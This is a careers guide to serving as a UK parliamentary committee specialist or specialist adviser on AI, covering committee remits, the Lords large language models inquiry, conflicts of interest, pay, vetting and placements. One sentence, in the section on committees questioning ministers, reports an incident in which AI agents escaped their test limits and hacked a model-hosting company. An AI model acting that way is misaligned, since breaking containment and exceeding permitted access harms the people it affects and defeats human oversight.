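# Working as a UK select committee specialist or specialist adviser on AI

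## What are these two jobs, and which committees need them for AI?

A select committee is a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament that investigates an area of policy and publishes reports on it. Its members may be MPs from the House of Commons, peers from the House of Lords, or both. Committee specialists and specialist advisers do much of the expert work behind the reports. Committee specialists, called policy analysts in the Lords, are salaried officials of Parliament who research, brief and draft for a committee all year round. Specialist advisers are outsiders, often academics, whom a committee takes on part-time for a particular subject. During 2026 several committees have taken up AI, on subjects ranging from jobs and medicine to the control of the most capable "frontier" models.

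### What a committee can do

Parliament and the government are different bodies, though people often confuse them, partly because ministers nearly always sit in Parliament as MPs or peers. The government consists of the Prime Minister, the other ministers and the departments they run. It makes policy, spends public money and drafts most new laws. Parliament votes on the laws, approves the spending and questions ministers about both.

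Select committees do a large share of that questioning. Most of those in the Commons follow one department each, under a system that dates from 1979. The chairs agreed a list of core tasks for committees in 2002. They are now reviewing whether that list still fits, according to *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026) by the Liaison Committee, which consists of all the chairs. Select committees' decisions do not bind ministers. This distinguishes them from Cabinet committees, which are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, as Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) explains.

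The committee's power is to ask questions in public. Under the standing orders, which are the rules of the House, a departmental committee in the Commons can send for witnesses and documents, publish evidence and report its conclusions. It usually starts by inviting witnesses. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its letters to the four companies three weeks before the hearing, along with questions it might ask them, including whether the law should require safety testing before a model's release. The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, and ministers may reject every recommendation.

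Committees also question ministers by letter. On 4 September 2026, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to ask the minister for AI about an incident in July in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, she also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and set a two-week deadline.

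The business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the same minister about AI regulation on 16 September and had an answer in a week. Narayan (2026) enclosed a newspaper article setting out the government's approach and wrote that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A chair can get a minister's position in writing within days, but the government may still be undecided.

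### The people in the committee office

Each committee has a small staff of officials. The clerk heads the staff and advises the members on procedure. Committee specialists, called policy analysts in the Lords, research the subject, brief the members and draft text for them. Operations staff organise the meetings, deal with witnesses and publish the evidence.

The House of Commons and the House of Lords each employ their own committee staff. These staff are not civil servants, because civil servants work for the government that the committee is examining. They serve all the committee's members, rather than the chair or a party, and stay in post when an election changes the membership. MPs, by contrast, hire the researchers in their own offices, who can be openly partisan.

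A committee specialist covers whatever the committee takes up, so the title can mislead an applicant who hopes to work only on AI. In February 2026 the Business and Trade Committee, as the business committee was then called, named seven priorities for the year. *Priorities for growth* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, lists AI and the future workforce first, followed by others including employment rights, inward investment and consumer protection. A specialist there could easily spend the spring on AI and the summer on something unrelated. The pace can also be high. By early July the committee had published seven major reports in seven weeks, according to its *The work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2026).

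### The outside adviser

Specialist advisers fill the gaps that this breadth leaves. Under the House of Commons (2001) standing orders, a committee may appoint them either "to supply information which is not readily available" or to explain complex matters within its remit. Committees have reason to use advisers for both purposes on AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is in technical literature that few MPs have time to read.

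Archy Kirkwood MP described the terms for specialist advisers in a written answer in Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. He was answering for the House of Commons Commission, which oversees the administration of the House. Each committee chooses its own advisers, normally for one subject or inquiry. The appointment typically stays valid until the end of the Parliament, in case the committee returns to the subject. Advisers are contractors, not employees of the House. The answer is more than twenty years old, but the wording of the power to appoint advisers hasn't changed.

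A *special* adviser does a different job. Special advisers are political appointees who help a minister with policy, the press and the party, and they normally leave when the minister does. A specialist adviser works for a committee with members from several parties and has to be useful to all of them.

People inside Parliament also confuse the titles "specialist adviser" and "special adviser". Kevin McNamara, the MP whose question Kirkwood was answering, asked in one sentence how many "specialist advisers" committees had employed and what the "special advisers" had cost. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights thanked Professor Karen Yeung as "our Special Adviser" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, although she had advised the committee, not a minister. It is therefore worth trying both terms when searching for past advisers or vacancies.

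| | Committee specialist or policy analyst | Specialist adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | House of Commons or House of Lords | None; works as a contractor |
| Length of appointment | Permanent post or fixed term | One subject or inquiry, often valid until the Parliament ends |
| Hours | A regular working week | Occasional days, as the inquiry needs them |
| Breadth of subject | Everything the committee takes up | The adviser's own field |
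| Who takes the decisions | The members | The members |

The bottom row matters for anyone with strong views on AI, because neither officials nor advisers have a vote. The members agree the text of a report, and they can strike out a paragraph that its drafter thought essential.

### What the 2026 reorganisation did to the science committee

Until the summer of 2026, the obvious Commons committee for AI work was the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It scrutinised the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was created in 2023 and was responsible for most AI policy. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the government announced that it would abolish the department. According to the committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026), the department's work is moving to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, the Cabinet Office,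 and an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The committee survived its department, but with a smaller remit. Research Agenda reported that it became the Science and Technology Committee under changes to the standing orders that went before the Commons on 14 September. Its official remit now covers only the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The Business and Trade Committee became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and took the lead on the enlarged department.

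When the Commons converts a committee in this way, the chair and members stay in place without a new election, according to a guide by the Hansard Society, which researches Parliament. Onwurah and Byrne both stayed on as chairs.

The Science and Technology Committee's formal remit is narrow, covering one small office, but its work covers much more. On 17 November it held a hearing on *Scientific research funding* (2026). It also has an inquiry into low-energy computing, which began when researchers pitched their work to members. The committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026) reports more than 300 public suggestions for future work, and concern about AI was one of the clear themes.

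The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's last big report under that name, *Rewiring the state* (2026), covered digital government and criticised the public sector's dependence on a handful of large technology suppliers. The committee's staff will probably still work on AI in science, research and public services. But they no longer follow a department in charge of AI, so the committee is less suitable than it was a year ago for someone who wants to work on AI regulation.

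### The business committee's open-ended inquiry

Byrne's committee had spent months on AI before the reorganisation. Its inquiry into AI, business and the workforce ended on 8 July, when members questioned a panel of three ministers about growth, computing capacity and dependence on the United States (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

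The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's new inquiry, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), opened on 13 October and turned to safety. The first panel consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the AI researcher Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the members about the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta then had to respond to that evidence.

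The last panel included the director of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. This mix reflects how the government now divides responsibility for AI. The minister for AI holds a joint post in those two departments, so a committee that follows only one of them has to seek evidence from the other as well.

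Most inquiries begin with a general call for written evidence, proceed to hearings and close after a report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would keep this inquiry open as individual pieces of work finish, with no planned end. It will issue targeted calls for evidence, each with its own questions, instead of one general call. It also plans to track its recommendations and others' commitments, and to return to unanswered questions. Staff will therefore follow one subject over a long period, which the usual cycle of inquiries seldom allows.

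The committee ordered the printing of the first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November, four weeks after the first hearing, and published it on 18 November. The members identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. For example, the government has no statutory power to access models, companies have no duty to report serious incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. On the day of publication, the committee also issued a call for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it wants the UK to help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

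The earlier inquiry may partly explain the speed, since the report cites a hearing from April. Permanent staff can carry material over from one inquiry to the next, while an adviser who joins for a single inquiry has less of it to hand.

The report's membership page, summary and list of contents name no specialist adviser, but the committee may still have had one. The place to check is the committee's formal minutes, where Commons committees record advisers' appointments and declared interests.

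### Human rights and the Lords

The Joint Committee on Human Rights did have a named adviser for its AI inquiry, which ran on a different timetable. The committee has twelve members, half from each House, and examines human rights across government, while each departmental committee examines one department. It launched the inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protects human rights when companies and public authorities use AI. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten hearings and reported on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

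Yeung, the adviser, holds a post across the law and computer science schools at the University of Birmingham. The inquiry's main question involved both fields, and few people inside or outside Parliament work in both. A fourteen-month inquiry also gives an outside expert time to contribute. An adviser has much less time to contribute to a report that members finish four weeks after the first hearing, unless the adviser has already been appointed.

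The Lords organises its committees by subject rather than by department, and in 2026 none is dedicated to AI. Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town noted "the absence of a specialist AI committee this year" in a debate on 22 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Policy analysts there work on AI through committees with wider briefs. The Lords Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry on AI and personalised medicine in March, and is examining why the health service takes up proven innovations so unevenly, according to HTN's *Personalised medicine and AI inquiry and call for evidence* (2026). Similarly, a committee responsible for communications and digital policy ran the Lords inquiry on large language models in 2023–24.

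## How do staff and advisers shape an inquiry?

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened its inquiry into large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a call for evidence on 7 July 2023. It published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, on 2 February 2024. According to the report, three officials worked on the inquiry: Daniel Schlappa as clerk, David Stoker as policy analyst and Rita Cohen as operations officer. The specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at the University of Oxford. They supported thirteen peers, chaired by Baroness Stowell of Beeston. Many of the inquiry's papers are public, so readers can follow much of the work from the first questions to the final recommendations.

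### Setting the scope

An inquiry often starts with a scoping note, an internal paper that suggests a subject and how much of it to cover. The House of Lords' *Policy Analyst*, a job advertisement that closed in January 2026, lists writing these notes among the duties. The members decide whether to take up the subject, and they agree the terms of reference, which are the questions the inquiry will try to answer.

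Commons staff tend to start advising on the subjects and terms of reference of inquiries once they have gained experience. The House of Commons' *Committee Specialist* (2024), an advertisement for a post with the science committee, lists finding witnesses, writing briefings and drafting as the earlier tasks.

The Lords committee made two choices at the start that affected everything afterwards. It would concentrate on large language models, as a contained case study, and it would look only one to three years ahead. Its six main questions covered:

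- how the models would develop
- the greatest opportunities and risks
- whether the government's White Paper of March 2023, which left AI mostly to existing regulators, dealt with the models adequately
- whether those regulators had the expertise and resources
- what other options there were
- how the UK compared with the EU, the US and China

The conclusions reflect both choices. The committee advised against extensive new law aimed only at large language models, but took no position on a broader AI law because that was outside the inquiry. It also judged the gravest risks largely by whether they were likely within three years, so a danger that a witness placed five or twenty years away was always likely to get less space.

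Advisers attend the committee's planning meetings, so an adviser who joins early enough can influence the inquiry's scope. It is unclear whether Wooldridge joined in time to do so.

### Collecting written evidence

Anyone may answer a call for evidence. George James, a Commons committee specialist, said that "evidence" means any contribution that addresses an inquiry's terms of reference. He was speaking at a training session run by Parliament's Knowledge Exchange Unit, which connects researchers with committees (transcript in UK Parliament, *Parliament for Researchers*, 2021). Staff publicise the call on social media and contact organisations likely to know the subject. An adviser can name important people who may not have seen the call.

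The large language models inquiry received more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee also asked regulators for evidence directly, so it didn't have to rely on them answering an open call. UK Parliament's *Large language models* lists the letters that Stowell sent to ten regulators, including Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, on 14 September 2023, and the replies all ten sent in October. The committee later concluded that the government was too slow to set up the central teams meant to support regulators.

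Submissions can also change the balance of an inquiry. The call for evidence mentioned copyright in one sentence of its introduction and in none of its six main questions. After authors, illustrators, musicians, publishers and newspapers wrote in, copyright became a full chapter with some of the report's strongest language. The committee's permanent remit includes the creative industries, so its members might well have taken up the subject anyway. The example still shows why staff should not treat the terms of reference as a finished outline.

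### Choosing the witnesses

Anyone can submit written evidence, but the members decide whom to invite as witnesses. Alex McMillan, a Lords clerk, described the process at the training session. A committee with three weeks of hearings typically has room for only eight to twelve witnesses. Members suggest some names, and the adviser, if there is one, may suggest others. Staff find the rest through news articles, web searches and the membership of government advisory groups.

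McMillan draws up a long list of possible witnesses and speaks to each one. She then assembles panels that cover the range of issues, so she leaves out a second expert on the same point. Witnesses have to express themselves well, and ideally they have not appeared before.

The same people keep coming back as witnesses, which McMillan called "a really big problem" in both Houses. One cause is lack of time. Ideally staff would read all the submissions and then choose witnesses from the people who wrote them, but the two jobs often overlap. Organisations also like to send their chief executives, which in many sectors produces panels of only white men. McMillan asks large organisations to recommend smaller ones, and Lords staff now consider the diversity of witnesses when they plan an inquiry.

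The large language models inquiry had the same timing problem. Written evidence closed on 5 September 2023. Two days later, in *Communications and Digital Committee to open inquiry into large language models* (2023), the committee announced its first hearing, which took place on 12 September. Staff could hardly have read all the submissions before choosing that panel. The report marks 20 of the inquiry's 41 witnesses as having given only oral evidence, though at least two of them came from organisations that had also submitted written evidence.

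The field was also small. At the hearing on 17 October, Professor Dame Wendy Hall mentioned that she had long sat on the board of the organisation run by Jeremy Silver, the witness beside her. Stowell replied, "It is obviously a small world in the AI/tech arena" (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

### How the panels became chapters

The 41 witnesses appeared in 13 panels, most of which covered a single theme. These themes closely match the report's chapters after the introduction.

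| Report chapter | Main panels, numbered in the order they appeared |
|---|---|
| 2. Future trends | 1: the government's AI taskforce, the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor and Stability AI |
| 3. Open or closed? | 8: Hugging Face, Mozilla.ai, Holistic AI and a safety engineer; 9: Meta and Microsoft |
| 4. A pro-innovation strategy? | 2: IBM, BT, a start-up and an investor, on opportunities; 4: Hall, Silver and Professor Dame Muffy Calder, on government strategy |
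| 5. Risk | 3: two computer science professors, a disinformation firm and a security firm |
| 6. International context | 6: specialists in technology law and in China |
| 7. Making the White Paper work | 5: the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and techUK; 10: four regulators |
| 8. Copyright | 7: publishers and lawyers |

The last three panels, with AI developers, the government's chief scientific adviser and the minister, covered subjects from several chapters. The report departs from the order of the hearings in a few places. The biggest change is in the position of the debate about "open" models, which outsiders can download and adapt, and "closed" ones, which their developers control. The committee heard its main witnesses on this in November, but put it near the front of the report because it expected competition between the two to determine who led the market.

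The match suggests that the staff and members had much of the report's structure in mind well before the hearings ended, so choosing a panel also helps shape the report. If no suitable witness appears on a subject, the chapter on it has to rely on written submissions and published research.

### Briefing the members

Before each hearing, staff write a briefing on the main issues and suggest questions. Janet Veitch, who had advised the Commons Women and Equalities Committee on two inquiries, told the training session that the adviser comments on the briefing and the questions. An adviser may also brief the members in private, particularly if the subject is new to them. In November 2023 each meeting of the Lords inquiry began with 20 or 30 minutes in private, according to the timetable in the committee's *Large language models*.

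Witnesses normally receive a list of likely questions too. McMillan warned researchers that neither the members nor the staff who write the questions are experts in the witness's field, so they may not ask the right ones. A computer scientist could be especially useful at this stage of an AI inquiry, because a generalist may not notice when a witness avoids a question by giving a technical answer.

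The members still control the hearing, and they can respond to witnesses in ways that no briefing could have planned. On the afternoon of 19 September, Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, said that nobody should rely on these models where a wrong answer could seriously affect someone's life (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Baroness Harding of Winscombe checked that she had understood him, adding "That feels like a big statement". She connected it with a distinction that a BT witness had drawn an hour earlier, between supporting a decision and making one.

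### Writing the draft

Committee specialists read submissions as they arrive and pick out strong research and new points. Veitch said that an adviser would also want to read them, to check that they cover the main arguments. Many submissions repeat one another, but the repetition helps to show who cares about which issues. According to the job advertisements, Lords analysts help draft reports with support from experienced colleagues, while Commons specialists produce drafts and lead inquiries.

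McMillan advised researchers to include a sentence or two that staff could quote, and to spell out what the committee should recommend. Ben Brooks of Stability AI did both at the first hearing. He said that weak action on competition had left the world with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and asked the government to make open innovation and competition in AI "an explicit policy objective". The report quotes him, and a few paragraphs later recommends that the government make market competition "an explicit policy objective". Lord Knight of Weymouth repeated Brooks's list in a House of Lords debate in November 2024, recorded in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

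Visits can also lead to recommendations. In December 2023 the members met small businesses at the offices of the software company Intuit, then visited Google and University College London. At the university they heard that the allocation of public money for AI doctorates was hurting institutions with a good record in research and spin-out companies. The report recommends a review of that funding.

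The draft also has to be acceptable to members from different parties. According to a Lords policy analyst in On Think Tanks' *Supporting think tanks series* (2013), staff ask members for their views on particular proposals, and a helpful chair negotiates between members and staff. The analyst admitted that the search for consensus can make recommendations rather broad, and that committees seldom recommend what the government would find politically implausible.

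Advisers can warn members when a compromise goes too far. Veitch said that an adviser could tell them it would not solve the problem, or that a quick remedy would make things worse later. But she stressed that the job was "not about pushing a single view". An adviser who used the draft to promote a favourite theory would expose the committee to the charge of ignoring the other side.

### What the members agreed

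The order to print the report is dated 29 January 2024, about nine weeks after the last hearing. The report contains 61 numbered conclusions and recommendations. The members thought the government's attention had shifted too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more support for business, universities and computing power, and more work on immediate harms such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination.

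The committee objected to safety crowding out other work, but it still wanted firm rules for the most powerful models. It recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. Developers would have to share the results with the government, which would gain powers to suspend a release or order a recall. The committee thought it would be naïve to depend on voluntary promises for long.

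On copyright, the members said it was unfair for technology firms to use other people's work commercially without permission or payment. If a voluntary process already under way between the two sides had not settled the dispute by spring 2024, the government was to set out options, including new legislation.

The committee treated catastrophic and existential risk separately. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, and thought this unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. Existential risk means a threat to human life worldwide, and the committee called concerns about it "exaggerated". It said such a threat was almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

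The evidence for the ten-year forecast was weaker than its wording suggests. Blunsom saw no strong existential risk from large language models, and Hall told members that AI would not wipe out humanity in their lifetimes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, broadly agreed about the models that existed then. But he called them a piece of the puzzle of building superintelligence, and said some distinguished colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. He was more conservative, but could not say with certainty that superintelligence was more than twenty years away. On this point, the members sided with the more reassuring experts.

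### The adviser's other jobs

Wooldridge was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The institute's incoming chief executive, Jean Innes, appeared on the first panel, and its head of AI governance, Florian Ostmann, appeared on the fifth. The report also used the institute's written evidence, including to define key terms.

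The institute also had an interest in the outcome. In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for the White Paper panel, Ostmann said that he led the institute's work on the AI Standards Hub, a partnership with two other bodies. The report later made accredited standards for AI an immediate priority. There is no sign that Wooldridge steered it that way, but this kind of overlap leads people to ask whether an adviser influenced the report.

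According to Appendix 1 of the report, he addressed this partly by agreeing with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry, and to avoid work intended to influence policy on its core topics while the inquiry was under way. His work for the committee was mainly technical advice, and he declared relevant interests to the members throughout.

These measures deal well with the risk that the institute would learn the committee's plans or lobby through its own director. They do less to stop Wooldridge's ties to the institute from affecting his advice. The appendix does not say whether he stood aside when the committee chose witnesses from the institute or weighed its evidence. It describes mitigations only for the institute, although he also sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a company that submitted written evidence. Blunsom and Wooldridge were both professors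 of computer science at Oxford.

In the same report, the committee recommended that for prominent AI roles the government publish the types of mitigation and confirm within six months of the appointment that they were complete. It had questioned the past investments of Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce. Wooldridge's entry meets the first part of this standard because it records what he agreed to, but it contains no separate confirmation that he and the institute kept to it.

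The stakes were lower for Wooldridge, who had no vote, than for Hogarth, who ran a public body. In such a small field, an expert with no ties to any witness would have been hard to find. On balance, the arrangements look reasonable for a technical adviser. The committee could have strengthened them by adding a sentence on how it handled evidence from organisations he worked with.

### Who was behind which conclusion?

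The public record rarely shows how staff and advisers shape an inquiry. According to the Lords analyst's account, committees publish everything except their private deliberations about the structure of hearings and the final report. Staff and advisers have most of their influence in those deliberations. The drafts of the large language models report are not public either, so outsiders cannot compare what the staff wrote with what the members agreed.

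The people involved have given only general accounts of what staff and advisers contributed. In the November debate Stowell thanked Wooldridge for "specialist and expert advice" and called Schlappa an "exceptional clerk", but credited neither with a particular finding. In the University of Oxford's *Professor of Computer Science assists House of Lords committee as specialist advisor*, Wooldridge said he had helped the inquiry to understand topics such as copyright and open and closed models, but not what he had advised.

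It can be hard to tell who an idea in a report came from, as with the call to rebalance government policy. On 17 October Stowell asked Hall about an apparent shift in the government's strategy towards safety. Hall replied that the taskforce's work was good but "very narrow", and three and a half months later the report criticised a "narrow view" of safety. The idea could have come from Hall, but Stowell's question had already raised the shift towards safety, and she may have written the question herself or taken it from a briefing by Stoker, Schlappa or Wooldridge.

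## How do people get these roles, and what do they pay?

The House of Commons and the House of Lords recruit committee staff in open competition, with published salaries and selection criteria. Starting pay in 2026 has been roughly £43,600 to £46,500. Committees appoint advisers less formally, sometimes based on a 250-word email. The standard fee for advisers in the Lords is £300 a day. Recent vacancies for both jobs have not been solely for AI, so applicants usually have to show how an AI background fits a broader post.

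### What the staff posts pay

In November 2024 the House of Commons advertised for a committee specialist in science, innovation and technology at £41,340–£47,975. By May 2026 the range had risen to £43,614–£50,374 for a specialist on its health committee. The House of Lords offered £45,500–£53,000 for the policy analyst post that closed in January 2026.

Both Houses normally make offers at the bottom of the pay range, and the Commons offers more only in exceptional circumstances. A new specialist can therefore expect to start on £43,614 and a new analyst on £45,500.

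On top of the starting salary, the Commons pays £12,634 a year into the civil service pension scheme and the Lords pays £13,181, although their staff are not civil servants. Annual leave starts at 30 days and rises to 35 after a year. Both Houses expect staff to spend about two days a week in Westminster.

More senior research posts in Parliament pay considerably more. The University of Portsmouth's *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* (2026) includes a vacancy for a senior transport researcher, paid £60,180 to £70,204, in the House of Commons Library, which answers MPs' questions and writes briefings.

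### Subject specialists and generalists

The Commons often recruits for a named committee and subject. Candidates for the 2024 post needed detailed knowledge of science, innovation and technology, and of the main people and organisations in the field. The subject can be much narrower, as in the House of Commons' *Committee Specialist (Railways Policy)* (2026), which was for someone to lead the transport committee's work on rail.

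The Lords post in January was for a generalist who supports different committees and moves between policy areas over time. Applicants needed a 2:1 degree or equivalent qualifications or experience, some professional or postgraduate experience in policy, and the ability to master new topics quickly. They did not need to be experts in a particular field. Some Lords posts are more specialised. The *International Policy Analyst* post, which closed in June 2026, required exceptional knowledge of international affairs and had a salary of £46,500.

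AI expertise helps an applicant directly in the Commons, but only when a suitable committee is hiring. Committees other than science and business can be suitable. In 2026 the health committee particularly wanted people who knew either the finances of the health and care system or its digital and information systems, so someone who had worked on medical AI could have made a good case. In the Lords, AI expertise mainly shows that the applicant can handle difficult material, since the next inquiry may be on a different subject.

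### What an applicant with an AI background can offer

The first of three criteria for the 2024 Commons post was the ability to research unfamiliar subjects to tight deadlines and turn the results into advice. A two-page briefing on a new bill, written in a week for someone who had to make a decision, is better evidence of this than a machine learning paper, because the paper's author already knew the field and probably had months to write it.

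Subject knowledge came second, and the Commons accepted experience in policy, research, practice or scrutiny. Testing models at the AI Security Institute or working on policy at a technology company would fit. But the committee also followed research funding, the space agency and the communications regulator, so an applicant who knew only about AI would have been weak on much of its work.

The third criterion was building trusted relationships with colleagues and outsiders at all levels. A good example might be a workshop or joint paper in which the applicant got, say, engineers and lawyers to agree on something, since having worked in a team is weak evidence on its own.

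The Lords puts more weight on writing, especially the ability to condense large volumes of material into a clear briefing. For the international post, it also asked applicants to prove they could produce balanced work, whatever their own political views. Having campaigned publicly for or against a pause in AI development need not rule an applicant out, but it helps to have written something that puts the other side's case fairly.

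### From the form to the interview

Applicants for Commons specialist posts fill in a form with evidence that they meet the main criteria. *Current Opportunities*, from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which briefs both Houses on research, explains how to do this for posts in POST and the Commons Library. It recommends describing the situation, the task, the action taken and the result. Candidates may then have to take a written test or give a presentation, and interviews typically last 45 minutes. Committee posts use the same kind of form, so presenting evidence this way should work for them too.

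Both Houses let applicants use AI for help with applications, but the examples must be true and come from the applicant's own experience. Either House may reject an application that presents AI-generated ideas as the applicant's own.

Vacancies don't stay open for long. The House of Commons posted the health vacancy on 11 May 2026 with a closing date of 25 May, and warned that it might close earlier if too many people applied. The online information session was on 22 May, three days before the deadline.

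### Vetting and nationality

Successful candidates for staff posts in either House must pass a criminal record check and a counter-terrorist check, which is a level of government security vetting. The posts are broadly open to:

- UK and Irish nationals
- Commonwealth nationals with the right to work in the UK
- nationals of the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and their family members, who have status under the UK's post-Brexit settlement scheme or qualify in a related category
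- some Turkish nationals with established rights to work in the civil service

These rules exclude many people who already work on AI in London. An Indian or Canadian researcher with the right to work can apply, but an American or Chinese researcher on a work visa generally can't unless they qualify through a second nationality or a family connection.

Time spent abroad can also cause problems with clearance. POST requires its fellows, who need the same counter-terrorist check, to have lived in the UK for at least three of the previous five years. It says that people who have spent less time there will not get clearance, and that the process usually takes six to twelve weeks. Advertisements for committee staff give no minimum, so recent arrivals may want to ask the recruitment team before applying.

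### How committees find advisers

The University of Portsmouth's *Lords Special Inquiry Home-Based Working Committee* (2025) reproduces a typical request for an adviser. The committee was about to start collecting evidence on remote and hybrid working and had to report by 30 November 2025. It wanted someone to help its members question the evidence, particularly the data.

Applicants had until 14 March to send up to 250 words on their expertise, their availability and why they would suit the role. The chair and staff would draw up a shortlist and might hold informal interviews, and the committee would make the final choice. The shortlist would "not necessarily be limited to those who respond to this advert", so an expert the staff already knew could get the job without applying.

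In January 2026, the Commons culture committee was looking for up to two advisers on the review of the BBC's charter. Applicants had to send a CV of up to two pages and a letter of up to 750 words covering their experience of policy work, their understanding of select committees, and how much time they could give at short notice (University of Portsmouth, 2026).

They also had to declare their interests, meaning anything a reasonable person might think could influence their advice. The committee's examples were financial interests and active membership of a political party or relevant campaign group. It would publish successful applicants' declarations on its website. An AI adviser would probably have to declare shares in AI companies, consultancy work, research grants from a developer and unpaid seats on advisory boards. Such ties don't always rule someone out, as Michael Wooldridge's appointment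 to the large language models inquiry showed.

### What advisers earn

Two other requests show how much the terms vary. The University of Portsmouth's *Select committees currently accepting written evidence* (2025) lists one from the Lords sub-committee that examines draft tax law. The other, from an expert panel attached to the Commons health committee, was for five volunteers.

| Committee and date | Fee | Time | Application |
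|---|---|---|---|
| Lords home-based working, March 2025 | £300 a day | At most one day a week while the House sits | Up to 250 words |
| Lords Finance Bill sub-committee, June 2025 | £375 a day | Usually at most two days a week | CV and short letter |
| Commons culture committee, January 2026 | Depends on experience and knowledge | About four days a month for a year | CV, letter and declaration of interests |
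| Commons health expert panel, January 2026 | None | One to two hours a week for up to six months | CV, letter and declaration of interests |

The adviser to the home-based working committee could work at most one day a week, and only in weeks when the House was sitting. Working 26 days would earn them £7,800 before tax. A Commons specialist on the starting salary earns just under £200 for each day actually worked, or about £250 with the employer's pension contribution. An adviser earns more per day but gets too few days' work to live on, and most advisers keep their main job.

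The culture committee disclosed its fee only on application, and the Commons doesn't seem to publish a current standard rate. The committee's advisers would work about 48 days over the year. That would come to £14,400 at the Lords rate, but the Commons may pay a different amount.

The Commons once tied advisers' fees to academic rank. In January 1982 it paid professors £50 to £70 a day and lecturers £22 to £42, according to Hansard (1982). One MP objected to the assumption that all advisers were academics, saying some of the best had nothing to do with universities. The culture committee now recruits from industry and policy jobs as well as academia.

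Fees have since risen in cash terms, but only slightly in recent years. The Lords typically paid £240 to £280 a day at the time of the Insurance Bill in 2014–15, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament. The 2025 rate of £300 is only £20 above the top of that range, although prices had risen by about a third. A senior AI researcher who could charge a company several times as much is unlikely to take the job for the fee.

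### Getting to know a committee

No committee appears to have been advertising for an AI adviser in early December 2026. Committees can also approach people directly, so experts who want the work should make themselves known to the staff before a vacancy appears.

Submitting written evidence is the simplest way to do this, and the University of Bath's *Latest research to policy engagement opportunities* lists two suitable open calls. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is taking evidence for its AI inquiry until 10 January 2027, and the science committee is taking evidence on the future of UK computing power until 15 January. The AI inquiry looks more promising because its committee plans further calls for evidence.

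A good submission can lead to an invitation to give oral evidence. Researchers can also contact committee staff with questions about an open inquiry, even during recess, according to the University of Portsmouth's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2026). A general offer of help is probably less useful to staff than a short email saying what the sender knows and which of the inquiry's questions that knowledge answers.

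The Knowledge Exchange Unit circulates adviser vacancies and calls for evidence in a weekly email. Universities often forward it, and people outside universities can subscribe directly. The University of York's *Engaging with Parliament* describes the unit as a first point of contact for any researcher who wants to work with Parliament.

### POST and other placements

POST offers a way into Parliament for people who aren't ready for a permanent job there or don't want to leave their university. Most of its schemes had closed by December 2026, according to POST's *Royal Society of Chemistry (RSC)* and UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads*.

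| Route | Who can apply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| POST PhD fellowship | Usually PhD students at UK institutions who meet the particular scheme's rules | Listed 2026 rounds closed |
| Policy internship run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder | PhD students with research council funding | 2027 round apparently closed |
| Thematic research lead for AI, digital and technology | Researchers who keep an academic post | Closed on 9 August |
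| POST physical sciences and digital adviser | People with relevant degrees or work experience | Last known vacancy closed in October 2025 |
| UKRI sector transition policy fellowship | Early and mid-career researchers | Open until 16 February 2027 |

A PhD fellowship normally lasts 13 weeks. Most fellows write a POSTnote, a short peer-reviewed briefing for MPs and peers, but some work for a select committee. Applicants write a sample briefing and don't need previous policy experience. Fellows can't choose their subject once they arrive, and POST often assigns one that is new to them. An AI researcher might spend the three months on flooding, which would be good practice for a generalist post in the Lords.

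Some schemes exclude most AI researchers. Loughborough University's *Prestigious Parliamentary Fellowship scheme opens for applications* (2026) describes a Midlands scheme for students in social science, life science, health and medicine at certain universities. This probably ruled out computer scientists, though a student of AI policy might have qualified. The scheme paid £8,128.50, or about £625 a week, and fellows had to cover their travel and accommodation from that.

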